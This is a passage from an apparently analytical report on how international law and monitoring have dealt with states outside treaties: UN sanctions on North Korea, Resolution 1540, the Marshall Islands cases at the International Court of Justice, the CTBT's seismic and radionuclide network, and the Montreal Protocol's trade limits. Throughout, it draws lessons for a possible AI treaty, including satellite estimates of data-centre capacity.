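MSMT, a sanctions monitoring team run by 11 governments, lists ten Security Council resolutions on North Korea from this period. Six followed nuclear tests, and the other four followed missile or rocket launches.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Order to disarm; bans on trade in heavy weapons and missile technology, and on luxury goods |
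| 1874, June 2009 | Nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | Ban on nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to investigate evasion |
| 2087, January 2013 | Satellite launch, December 2012 | More people and companies under sanctions |
| 2094, March 2013 | Nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | Limits on banking and cash transfers; compulsory inspection of suspicious cargo |
| 2270, March 2016 | Nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
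| 2321, November 2016 | Nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | Cap on coal exports |
| 2356, June 2017 | Missile launches | More people and companies under sanctions |
| 2371, August 2017 | Long-range missile tests, July 2017 | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375, September 2017 | Nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports; no new permits for workers abroad |
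| 2397, December 2017 | Long-range missile test, November 2017 | Oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; all workers abroad to go home within two years |

The early resolutions mostly targeted weapons and the people who traded in them. From 2016 the Council targeted the whole economy. By then North Korea had tested four nuclear devices, so the strongest measures came too late to stop it from learning how to build a bomb.

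Those later measures did hurt North Korea's trade. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86% in 2018. North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017, but it is hard to credit the sanctions for that, because it may have learned what it needed from its six tests and it has kept producing material for weapons.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. It had no proven bomb when it left the NPT. IAEA inspectors returned for a time under a later deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the agency now relies mainly on satellite images. These showed an extension being added to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, between mid-September and late October 2026 (AsiaOne, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment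 plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). Two months earlier, the agency had reported another new enrichment building there and said that the activity violated the Council's resolutions (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026).

North Korea might have built even more warheads without sanctions, though nobody can measure how many. But it has found ways to earn money despite the sanctions. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working abroad years after the 2019 deadline for sending them home. They earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China and a growing number were in Russia, although both countries had voted for the ban. Some of those in Russia were building military drones, and Russia disguised workers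 as students by giving them student visas.

North Korea earned more from theft, stealing over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to American figures in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reported that most of it came from a single theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit that February. An embargo depends on governments to enforce it, and it does little to stop income that needs no willing trading partner.

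### Resolution 1540, a rule for every state

The orders to North Korea apply to one country's weapons. The Council can also make a general rule for all states, as it did in Resolution 1540 of April 2004, shortly after Pakistan's admission about Abdul Qadeer Khan's exports. The treaties then in force mainly covered the actions of governments and left gaps that a private dealer or a terrorist group could use.

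Resolution 1540 requires every state to do the following:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use these weapons;
- account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their export and movement across borders.

The Council acted under Chapter VII, so these duties bind India, Israel and Pakistan as much as any party to the NPT. A committee collects reports from governments on what they have done. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that does nothing.

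Several governments objected to the Council acting as a legislator. States normally make general rules by negotiating treaties, which any state can refuse to join. In this case fifteen governments, five of them with vetoes, wrote a permanent rule for more than 190, and national parliaments had to turn it into law. India warned that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, disputed the Council's right to legislate but voted for the resolution. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years and that terrorists might act sooner. The Council had already made one such rule, on terrorist financing, after the attacks of September 2001. Paulus and Müller treat the legal limits of this "legislative role" as still debated.

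Resolution 1540 targets non-state actors partly because the existing treaties did not cover them, and partly because the Council could not agree on anything broader. A rule against states' own weapons would have applied to the five permanent members and to Pakistan. By its terms, the resolution does not change the rights and duties of parties to the existing weapons treaties. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a government's own weapons laboratory is outside its scope.

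An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to license large training runs, guard the most capable models against theft and control chip exports. It would cover more of its field than Resolution 1540 does, because private companies build most advanced AI. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one not acting under a state's lawful authority. If the AI version kept that definition, a government could exempt a company by authorising its work. The rule would then help against developers who looked for a country with no AI laws, but not against a government that wanted the forbidden model for itself.

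### Vetoes for the five and for their friends

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a Chapter VII order aimed at itself. The UN Charter requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but not from votes on Chapter VII orders. A permanent member that stays outside an AI treaty can therefore also block any Council order that would impose similar obligations on it.

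A permanent member can also veto measures against a friendly state, even after supporting earlier ones. China and Russia voted for all ten resolutions on North Korea, but in May 2022 they vetoed tighter sanctions proposed after new missile launches. By 2024 Russia was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated sanctions evasion since 2009. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The veto ended the panel's work on 30 April, including its investigation of arms shipments to Russia itself.

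Russia could not end the sanctions with a veto. The panel's mandate needed regular renewal, which one veto could prevent, but the sanctions have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The same thing has happened with Iran. In October 2026 the British ambassador said that vetoes had ended the panel on Iran but that the sanctions still bound every UN member, according to Newsroom America. A Council order on AI should therefore give inspectors a mandate that lasts until the Council votes to end it.

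In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the UN panel on North Korea. No Security Council veto can close the new team. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It uses its members' intelligence as well as public sources, and it has produced three reports in two years. Before publishing its report on North Korean workers abroad, it gave 35 countries a chance to respond.

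The team also has no UN mandate. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give it less authority than a body the Council had created. Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reported that North Korea calls the team's work "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN. All eleven members of the team are Western states or American allies, which makes that charge easier to repeat. The team can still publish evidence that governments use to impose their own sanctions, which is most of what the old panel's reports could achieve once the Council was divided.

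### Which states an order on AI could reach

A Security Council order on AI could bind a state that has no veto and no permanent member willing to use one for it. Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have no veto, but several could expect help from the United States or another permanent member. The United States would probably protect Israel, and Russia might well protect North Korea again.

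The Council would also have to find that the AI programme threatened international peace. The Charter leaves that judgement to the Council, which found in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. It would be harder to get the order past China and the United States, either of which could veto it. They might allow it if they had accepted limits themselves and did not want companies to escape them by moving to a third country. If either of them were the state outside the treaty, it would have little reason to help the Council establish that such limits can bind non-parties.

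With both of them in favour, the Council could act within days, as it did in 2006. It could order the outside state to admit inspectors and order every UN member to stop selling it chips. The embargo would quickly affect a state that had to import its chips and had few in stock. A state that had already filled its data centres could not expand them, but it could keep training models on the chips it had.

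## The Marshall Islands cases: taking nuclear states to court, including those outside the treaty

No state has a veto at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, filed cases there against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to meet a duty to negotiate disarmament. It treated four of them (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) as outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only three cases went forward, and the Court dismissed those without deciding whether the duty binds states that never joined the treaty.

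### Why only three cases went forward

The Court's jurisdiction depends on consent, which a state can give in advance through a declaration under Article 36 of the Court's Statute. States that have made such declarations can bring cases against each other. The Marshall Islands made its declaration on 24 April 2013 and filed its nine applications exactly a year later. Pakistan had made its declaration in 1960, India in 1974 and the United Kingdom in 2004, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Republic of the Marshall Islands files Applications against nine States* (2014).

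The other six had made no such declaration. Under the Court's rules, a state can still file an application against them, but the Court only forwards it to the accused state. Unless that state consents, the Court does not list the case and the judges take no action. None of the six consented, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Withholding consent broke no rule, and they never had to defend their nuclear policies in court.

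| | Had accepted the Court's jurisdiction | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the NPT | United Kingdom | China, France, Russia, United States |
| Outside the NPT | India, Pakistan | Israel, North Korea |

Two states therefore had to answer before the Court even though they had never promised by treaty to negotiate disarmament, while four that had made that promise did not. China, Russia and the United States were among the six states that had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Even if a rule on AI became customary law, no state could bring these three before the Court for breaking it unless they agreed.

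### The claim against India and Pakistan

The case against the United Kingdom rested on Article VI of the NPT, in which each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the Marshall Islands argued that the same duties "apply to all States as a matter of customary international law". It said India and Pakistan were breaching these duties by enlarging and improving their arsenals and by planning to rely on them for decades. It asked the Court to order both countries to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations themselves.

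The argument had some support. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court had said unanimously that "there exists an obligation" to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but that sentence does not specify which states it binds. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) describes the evidence that persuaded one judge, Antônio Cançado Trindade. The General Assembly had passed resolutions on nuclear disarmament for more than fifty years, and in 1995 and 2009 the Security Council had called on all states to negotiate, whether or not they had joined the NPT. India itself had voted for many of the Assembly's resolutions.

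### What such a claim must prove

In 2018 the International Law Commission set out in detail how to prove the two elements of a customary rule, general practice and acceptance as law.

A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part, and there is no minimum period, although some time must pass. Breaches do not necessarily defeat the rule. A state that breaks a rule but denies doing so, or claims an exception, confirms that the rule exists. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model and lied about it would therefore damage an emerging custom less than one that trained it openly and claimed the right to do so.

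Acceptance as law means that states follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it, not merely because it is convenient or politically useful. If governments held back large training runs for a year because they feared an accident, their common practice would not become law. Other states' silence can sometimes count as acceptance, but only if they knew about the practice and had reason to object, so silence about a training run they had never heard of would not count.

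The conduct of a treaty's parties is limited evidence that a rule has become custom, since they may be complying only because the treaty obliges them to. The Commission therefore gives particular weight to how parties treat non-parties and how non-parties behave. Near-universal membership can suggest that a rule has become custom, but the attitude of the remaining states still matters, and for the NPT those are the states that built nuclear weapons outside it.

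Courts must also look at the practice of "specially affected" states, which the Commission defines as those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. It added that the term does not refer to a state's power. The Commission had reason to clarify this because the United States has used the idea to claim that it and other powerful states have a privileged role in making custom, according to *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018). Sulaiman's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (2025) argues that poorer countries can use the same doctrine to gain more influence over custom.

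The Marshall Islands, whose people suffered from nuclear testing, has a good claim to be specially affected by nuclear weapons. A country harmed by a serious AI accident could make a similar claim about AI. But the claim would only add that country's practice to the evidence from the leading AI states.

### How a few AI states could block a rule or escape it

Suppose 150 states joined a treaty that capped the training of AI models, and all of them complied. Their restraint would be weak evidence of a custom, because most could not have trained a model above the cap anyway. The Commission says that the states taking part in a practice should include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule. For a cap near the frontier, those are mainly the United States and China, so no custom would form if both openly trained models above the cap.

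If only one of them held out, a custom might still form, because the practice does not have to be perfectly uniform. The hold-out could then rely on the persistent objector rule, which exempts a state from a custom if it objects while the custom is forming, for as long as it keeps objecting. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it when silence would suggest that it had given up. Objecting takes little effort, since a written or spoken statement is enough.

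The American statement to the Security Council in September 2025, rejecting centralised international control of AI, looks like the start of such a record. But the United States was objecting to institutions, and the statement may not be clear enough to cover a specific limit on training. The United States would probably need to object again once other states began to treat that limit as law.

Persistent objectors sometimes give way. Some states opposed the rule letting countries claim territorial waters up to 12 miles from their coasts, but dropped their objections as part of a wider package on the law of the sea. This suggests that bargaining may do more than legal argument to win over a state that holds out on AI. The Commission also left open how the persistent objector rule applies to peremptory norms, the few rules no state may depart from, such as the ban on genocide, but a numerical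 limit on training is nowhere near having that status.

A state cannot exempt itself from a customary rule once the rule exists. A country with no AI industry that did not object while the rule was forming would have to follow it if it later built an industry. A customary rule on AI could therefore bind latecomers but not the states that were ahead from the start and objected in time, which the latecomers would reasonably resent.

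### The judgments of October 2016

The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 because it found no dispute between the Marshall Islands and India, Pakistan or Britain. The vote was nine to seven in India's case and, according to Dawn's *Top UN court rejects Marshalls nuclear case against Pakistan, India*, the same in Pakistan's. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the judges split eight to eight in the British case and that President Ronny Abraham broke the tie with a casting vote.

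The Court can decide only disputes that, in principle, already exist when a state files its case. The majority held that the evidence must show that the accused state "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the filing state positively opposed its views. The filing state need not have protested formally or negotiated first, but the accused state must have been able to tell that the filing state was accusing it of breaking the law.

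The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament, which the Court read as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that India attended, the Marshall Islands went further and said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the conference was about the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and the speech did not mention any specific conduct by India, so the Court thought India had no need to reply.

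The Court also refused to treat the application, or the two sides' arguments in the proceedings, as creating a dispute, because a state could then be sued before it had any chance to respond to the complaint. India's growing arsenal did not help the Marshall Islands either, since neither speech had given details of India's conduct.

The Court had no jurisdiction to consider the merits of the case, so it did not decide whether customary international law imposes a duty to negotiate disarmament, or whether India had complied with any such duty.

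Judges Abdulqawi Yusuf, who rejected the awareness test, and Dalveer Bhandari voted with the majority but had a different reason for finding no dispute. They pointed out that India had long called for nuclear disarmament, so its stated views were close to those of the Marshall Islands. This is a better argument than the one about awareness, but it oddly means that India's votes for disarmament, which were evidence that the customary duty existed, also helped India avoid a ruling on whether it had broken that duty.

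### The dissenters' answer

The dissenters thought the majority had invented the awareness requirement. James Crawford found no such test in the Court's earlier cases and thought the test was hard to distinguish from a duty to give formal notice, which the Court said it was not imposing. He saw this as a dispute among many states, in which the Marshall Islands had taken a side before filing. Mohammed Bedjaoui asked how there could be no dispute when one state accused another of breaking the law and the other denied it.

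Bedjaoui added that the Marshall Islands could fix the defect by sending a diplomatic note of a few lines and then filing again. Hisashi Owada, who was in the majority, accepted that a new case might not meet the same objection. But Peter Tomka, who like Bedjaoui rejected the majority's test, warned that a state that learned from such a note that a case was coming could withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction before the application arrived.

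Cançado Trindade went furthest and concluded that nuclear disarmament is already a duty under customary law. He argued that a small group of nuclear-armed states could not escape the General Assembly's resolutions by voting against them, and that human survival should not depend on their consent. His argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's test, which treats the practice of the states most involved as indispensable evidence, but it would appeal to many people worried about AI.

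Tomka's reason for ending the case may matter more for AI. Tomka found there was a dispute, but joined the majority in a second vote, of ten to six, against proceeding to the merits. No country can negotiate disarmament alone, and Tomka thought the Court could not judge India's conduct without hearing from the other nuclear powers. Xue Hanqin, who voted with the majority, also doubted that a collective failure could be divided into a series of disputes between pairs of states. Crawford thought the problem of absent states should wait until the merits. A government accused of racing to build dangerous AI would make the same defence, that it was willing to stop if its rivals did, and those rivals would not be in court.

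### The South China Sea: a ruling without enforcement

The Philippines had a stronger legal position when it began arbitration against China in 2013 over their rival claims in the South China Sea. Both were parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows one party to take certain disputes to arbitration without the other's further consent, and allows the tribunal to continue even if one side stays away. China refused to take part, but in July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights in the disputed waters had no legal basis.

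China has never accepted the award. China Military Online's *Invalid South China Sea "arbitration" belongs in dustbin of history* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, argues that the arbitration violated the principle of state consent. The six nuclear-armed states that ignored the Marshall Islands could rely on that principle, but China's argument is weaker because it had consented to arbitration by joining the convention. China had excluded some disputes, including those over sea boundaries, and argued that the exclusions covered the Philippine claims. The tribunal had the power to settle that question and ruled against China on most of the claims.

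The tribunal could not make China comply with its award. A Philippine military photograph in *10 Years On* (Connaroe, 2026) shows Chinese coast guard crews blocking Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024. In July 2026, on the award's tenth anniversary, China's ambassador in Manila called the award "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*).

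Other governments can still cite the award as a legal finding. *China rejects joint hype over 'SCS Arbitration Award' 10 years on* (Feng, 2026) reports that fourteen of them, including Japan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the United States, reaffirmed it in a joint statement that month. The United States has never joined the convention, so no state could bring it before such a tribunal. The Marshall Islands, by contrast, obtained no finding about India or Pakistan that anyone could cite.

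Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the law of the sea convention and make arbitration compulsory for every party, and the draft agreement on superintelligence already has a dispute clause. A party that ignored a ruling would at least have a public finding against it. For a state outside the treaty, the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. This would not require that state's consent, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it, but the opinion would not be binding. The Marshall Islands drew much of its argument from the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but as Xue noted, twenty years after that opinion states had collectively failed to deliver the disarmament it called for.

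## The nuclear test ban: monitoring a state that never signed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. It opened for signature in September 1996 but has still not entered into force, so strictly speaking it has no parties. North Korea never signed it and is the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century. The treaty's signatories had built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests without needing North Korea's consent. The network is the best example so far of monitoring a state outside a treaty, but the same sensors could not detect the training of an AI model, because training causes no explosion.

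### The network

A preparatory body in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the network with nearly 300 staff and about $130 million a year, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026). The full plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 307 of these 337 facilities as meeting its standards, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

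| Facility | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | The same, with data sent on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 73 | 80 |
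| Radionuclide laboratory | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 14 | 16 |

China, Russia and the United States all host monitoring stations, although none of them is among the treaty's ratifying states. The treaty will oblige its parties to supply data from these stations only once it is in force, so for now the network depends on voluntary cooperation. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* mentions a 2020 American complaint that China was blocking the organisation's access to China's seismic sensors.

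### From a signal to a located event

Computers in Vienna first search each station's data separately and record the time and size of any disturbance and the direction it came from. They then work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, which is difficult because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day. Waves reach the nearest stations first, so the differences in arrival time show roughly where the event took place.

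CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three automatic lists of events, which member states receive within one, four and six hours. Analysts then check every entry, discard about half as false, and look for events the computers missed.

Another program separates explosions from earthquakes by comparing the events with known patterns. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves and weaker shear waves. In an earthquake the rock slips sideways, and the shear waves are usually stronger. The program also rules out events deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

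Shock waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To establish that it was nuclear, the network needs to detect radioactive material, usually xenon gas, which can leak from an underground test and drift for thousands of kilometres. The organisation reports its findings, and each member state decides for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

### North Korea's six tests

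The yields below come from Yao and colleagues (2018), as listed on core-man's web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The detections come from the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

| Test | Estimated yield, kilotons | What the network detected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.48 | Signals at more than 20 seismic stations; xenon in Canada |
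| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | Signals at more than 60 seismic stations |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Magnitude 4.9; signals at 94 seismic and 2 infrasound stations; xenon in Japan and Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | An event of similar size and location to the 2013 test |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | A seismic event |
| 3 September 2017 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | Magnitude 6.1; signals at more than 100 facilities |

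North Korea's 2006 test was small, and only about 60% of the network was working at the time. Even so, two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up traces of xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. In 2013 the organisation sent its data to member states before North Korea had announced that year's test.

The network is better at detecting a test than at measuring its size. *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019) puts the largest test at about 250 kilotons, more than twice the figure in the table, with a plausible range of 148 to 328 kilotons. American intelligence had estimated 140 kilotons, according to Defense One's *North Korea's Nuclear Bomb Is Much Bigger than Previously Thought* (2019). These estimates depend partly on how deep researchers think the bomb was and what kind of rock they think surrounded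 it, and North Korea has not let anyone in to check.

No station detected radioactivity from the 2017 test. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) therefore described the event as consistent with a man-made explosion but could not classify it as nuclear. Few people doubted that it was nuclear, because North Korea had announced a test and a chemical explosion of that size would have required 100,000 tonnes of explosive underground.

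Monitoring North Korea's nuclear tests did not require its permission. The monitoring network's stations in other countries detected the shock waves that travelled through the rock and the xenon that the wind carried across the border. From the second test on, the explosions it recorded also violated Security Council orders. But these were fairly easy cases, because North Korea wanted the world to know it had the bomb.

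### What remains out of reach without inspections

Under the treaty, a party that suspects a nuclear explosion will be able to request an on-site inspection. Inspectors could then look for evidence such as radioactive gas seeping from the soil. They cannot do this anywhere until the treaty enters into force. In 2017 the analysts located the North Korean explosion to within 109 square kilometres, precise enough for an inspection under the treaty's rules, but nobody had the right to carry one out.

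The organisation still practises inspections. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an exercise in Namibia. One team played the inspectors and others played the inspected state, at a site where organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary test.

A dispute over China shows why inspections matter. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The CTBTO's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events there that day, 12 seconds apart (Floyd, CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far too small for its data to show their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also examined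 the data and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The United States alleges that China hid the test by detonating it in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock wave. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American scientific review that found this could reduce the apparent size of a test in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion muffled by a factor of 40 would look like one of 7.5 tonnes. According to the same review, tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help a country improve its weapon designs, so a hidden test could be worthwhile. But China would find it hard to predict how well a cavity would muffle a test. At known test sites, analysts can also compare new signals with recordings of old tests and may detect explosions of only a few tonnes.

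Inspectors might have settled the matter if they had reached Lop Nur soon after the event. Without an inspection, neither country can show whether the American accusation against China is true. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". It suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites until the treaty takes effect. Such measures would be useful, but any of these states could refuse them.

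### The rule that all 44 states must ratify

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after 44 named states, all with nuclear technology, have ratified it. By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports one of that year's ratifications, but Tonga is not among the 44 and so did not bring the treaty any closer to taking effect. Nine of the named states are missing:

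- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not among the ratifying states.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, according to the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of a conference on the treaty. A party must give six months' notice before leaving the treaty, but this rule did not bind Russia because it was not yet a party. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, write that Russian officials presented the move as a response to the United States' failure to ratify. Russia remains a signatory. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution on the treaty and said it was not pursuing ratification.

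There is a good reason to require every important state to ratify. Under the 44-state rule, no nuclear power has to give up testing by treaty before its rivals do. France and the United Kingdom ratified in 1998, so if 60 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have bound them long ago while China and the United States stayed free to test.

The drawback of requiring 44 named states to ratify is that any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force, even if it has never signed. North Korea can prevent inspections in Brazil or Japan by not ratifying. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had required Syria's ratification, its inspectors could not have started work anywhere before 2013, when Syria joined.

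If the test ban treaty had needed fewer ratifications to take effect, China could still have stayed outside it and kept inspectors away from its test site at Lop Nur, but it could not have stopped them from visiting the states that had joined.

The treaty has had some effect even without entering into force. States have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The treaty is only part of the reason, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. But it gave governments a shared standard, and the monitoring network made it much harder to break that standard unnoticed.

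Drafters of an AI treaty will face the same choice. If the treaty cannot take effect until China and the United States ratify it, neither country has to limit its AI companies while the other carries on, but either can keep the treaty from taking effect. Getting two or three required states to ratify would at least be easier than getting all 44 that the CTBT requires. The drafters could also let the states that have ratified drop the requirement after, say, three years. The CTBT has no such provision. Its ratifying states hold conferences to encourage the others to ratify, the fourteenth of them in 2025, but they cannot change the requirement at these conferences.

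It would make sense for the signatories of an AI treaty to start monitoring early, as the CTBT's did. The CTBT's signatories set up their preparatory body two months after the treaty opened for signature, and most of the monitoring network was running while the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

### National technical means

Governments also monitor other countries with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known in arms control as national technical means. The CTBT's text, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lets parties use information from these sources if they gather it in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. It also forbids parties from interfering with such monitoring, though they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

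These rules would apply only between parties, but a state needs no treaty to look at a non-party from orbit. No state has sovereignty over outer space, so a satellite may pass over any country and photograph it. A spy plane, however, needs a country's permission to enter its airspace. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may hack into computers abroad, which would probably reveal the most about an AI programme. A non-party is also free to block a satellite's view by putting a roof over its cooling equipment or building underground.

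Other governments may not believe evidence from one country's intelligence services. When the American official Christopher Yeaw presented details of the alleged Chinese test, he acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments. The CTBTO avoids much of this problem by giving all signatories the same data, which they can analyse for themselves.

### What satellites can show about a data centre

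Large AI data centres are hard to hide during construction. The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of them, last updated on 23 November 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. Its *Methodology* explains that the group's researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then use more images, building permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

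Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or around the building. Analysts can count the cooling units and fans in a satellite image and measure the fans' diameter. But the image does not show how fast the fans turn, so capacity estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two, according to TechSpot.

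An error of this size matters for a treaty. Suppose that the cooling equipment at one site could serve either 300 or 600 megawatts, and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site would then hold either 200,000 or 400,000 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 145 days with 200,000 chips and 72 days with 400,000. Other governments would not know which of these periods they had to respond. Not knowing which chips are inside would add to the error, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

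Observers can also miss whole sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Epoch AI's database as a record of construction in the United States, where permits and company statements are often public. Epoch AI has since also looked abroad, and in November 2026 it published a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. A secretive government would publish little and could spread its chips among ordinary-looking buildings. A total based on known sites should therefore be treated as a minimum.

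Chip purchases offer a partial check. If a country has bought a million advanced chips and its known data centres could hold only 600,000, the other 400,000 must be elsewhere, perhaps in storage or at a site nobody has found. This works less well for smuggled chips, and hardly at all for chips a country makes itself and does not report.

### What satellites cannot show

Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. According to Epoch AI, companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. A site training a forbidden model may look the same from above as one answering ordinary questions. Outsiders cannot see which model is being trained, with what data and methods, how capable it has become, or what safeguards it has.

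Estimates of a nuclear test's yield and a data centre's power are both uncertain by about a factor of two, but the error matters less for a test. North Korea's 2017 explosion was a nuclear test, which the CTBT forbids, whether its yield was 109 or 250 kilotons. Even a perfect measurement of a data centre's power would not show that anyone had broken a limit on training.

The CTBTO can only report a nuclear test after it has happened, but monitors of an AI treaty may have earlier warning. A large data centre can take a year or more to build, so other governments may see a non-party's computing capacity growing before it starts a dangerous training run. They could use that time to negotiate or to restrict chip sales.

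The draft agreement on superintelligence has provisions on intelligence gathering. Parties to an AI treaty could pay for a joint centre that gives all of them the same images and estimates, as the CTBTO does with its seismic data. The centre could warn them that a state outside the treaty had enough chips to train a model above the treaty's limit. To find out whether that state was training one, they would need its cooperation, a source inside the programme or access to its computers.

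## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits that made staying outside costly

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives states a reason to join by barring its parties from trading in those chemicals with non-parties. Monitoring a non-party gives it no such reason. Every state eventually joined, partly because of the trade limits, which put more pressure on countries with large export industries than on countries that could supply themselves. An AI treaty could include similar limits, but AI models are much harder to stop at a border than physical goods such as refrigerators.

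The ozone layer absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and clean electronic circuits. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so a country outside the treaty could benefit from cuts that other countries paid for and also take over the CFC business they gave up.

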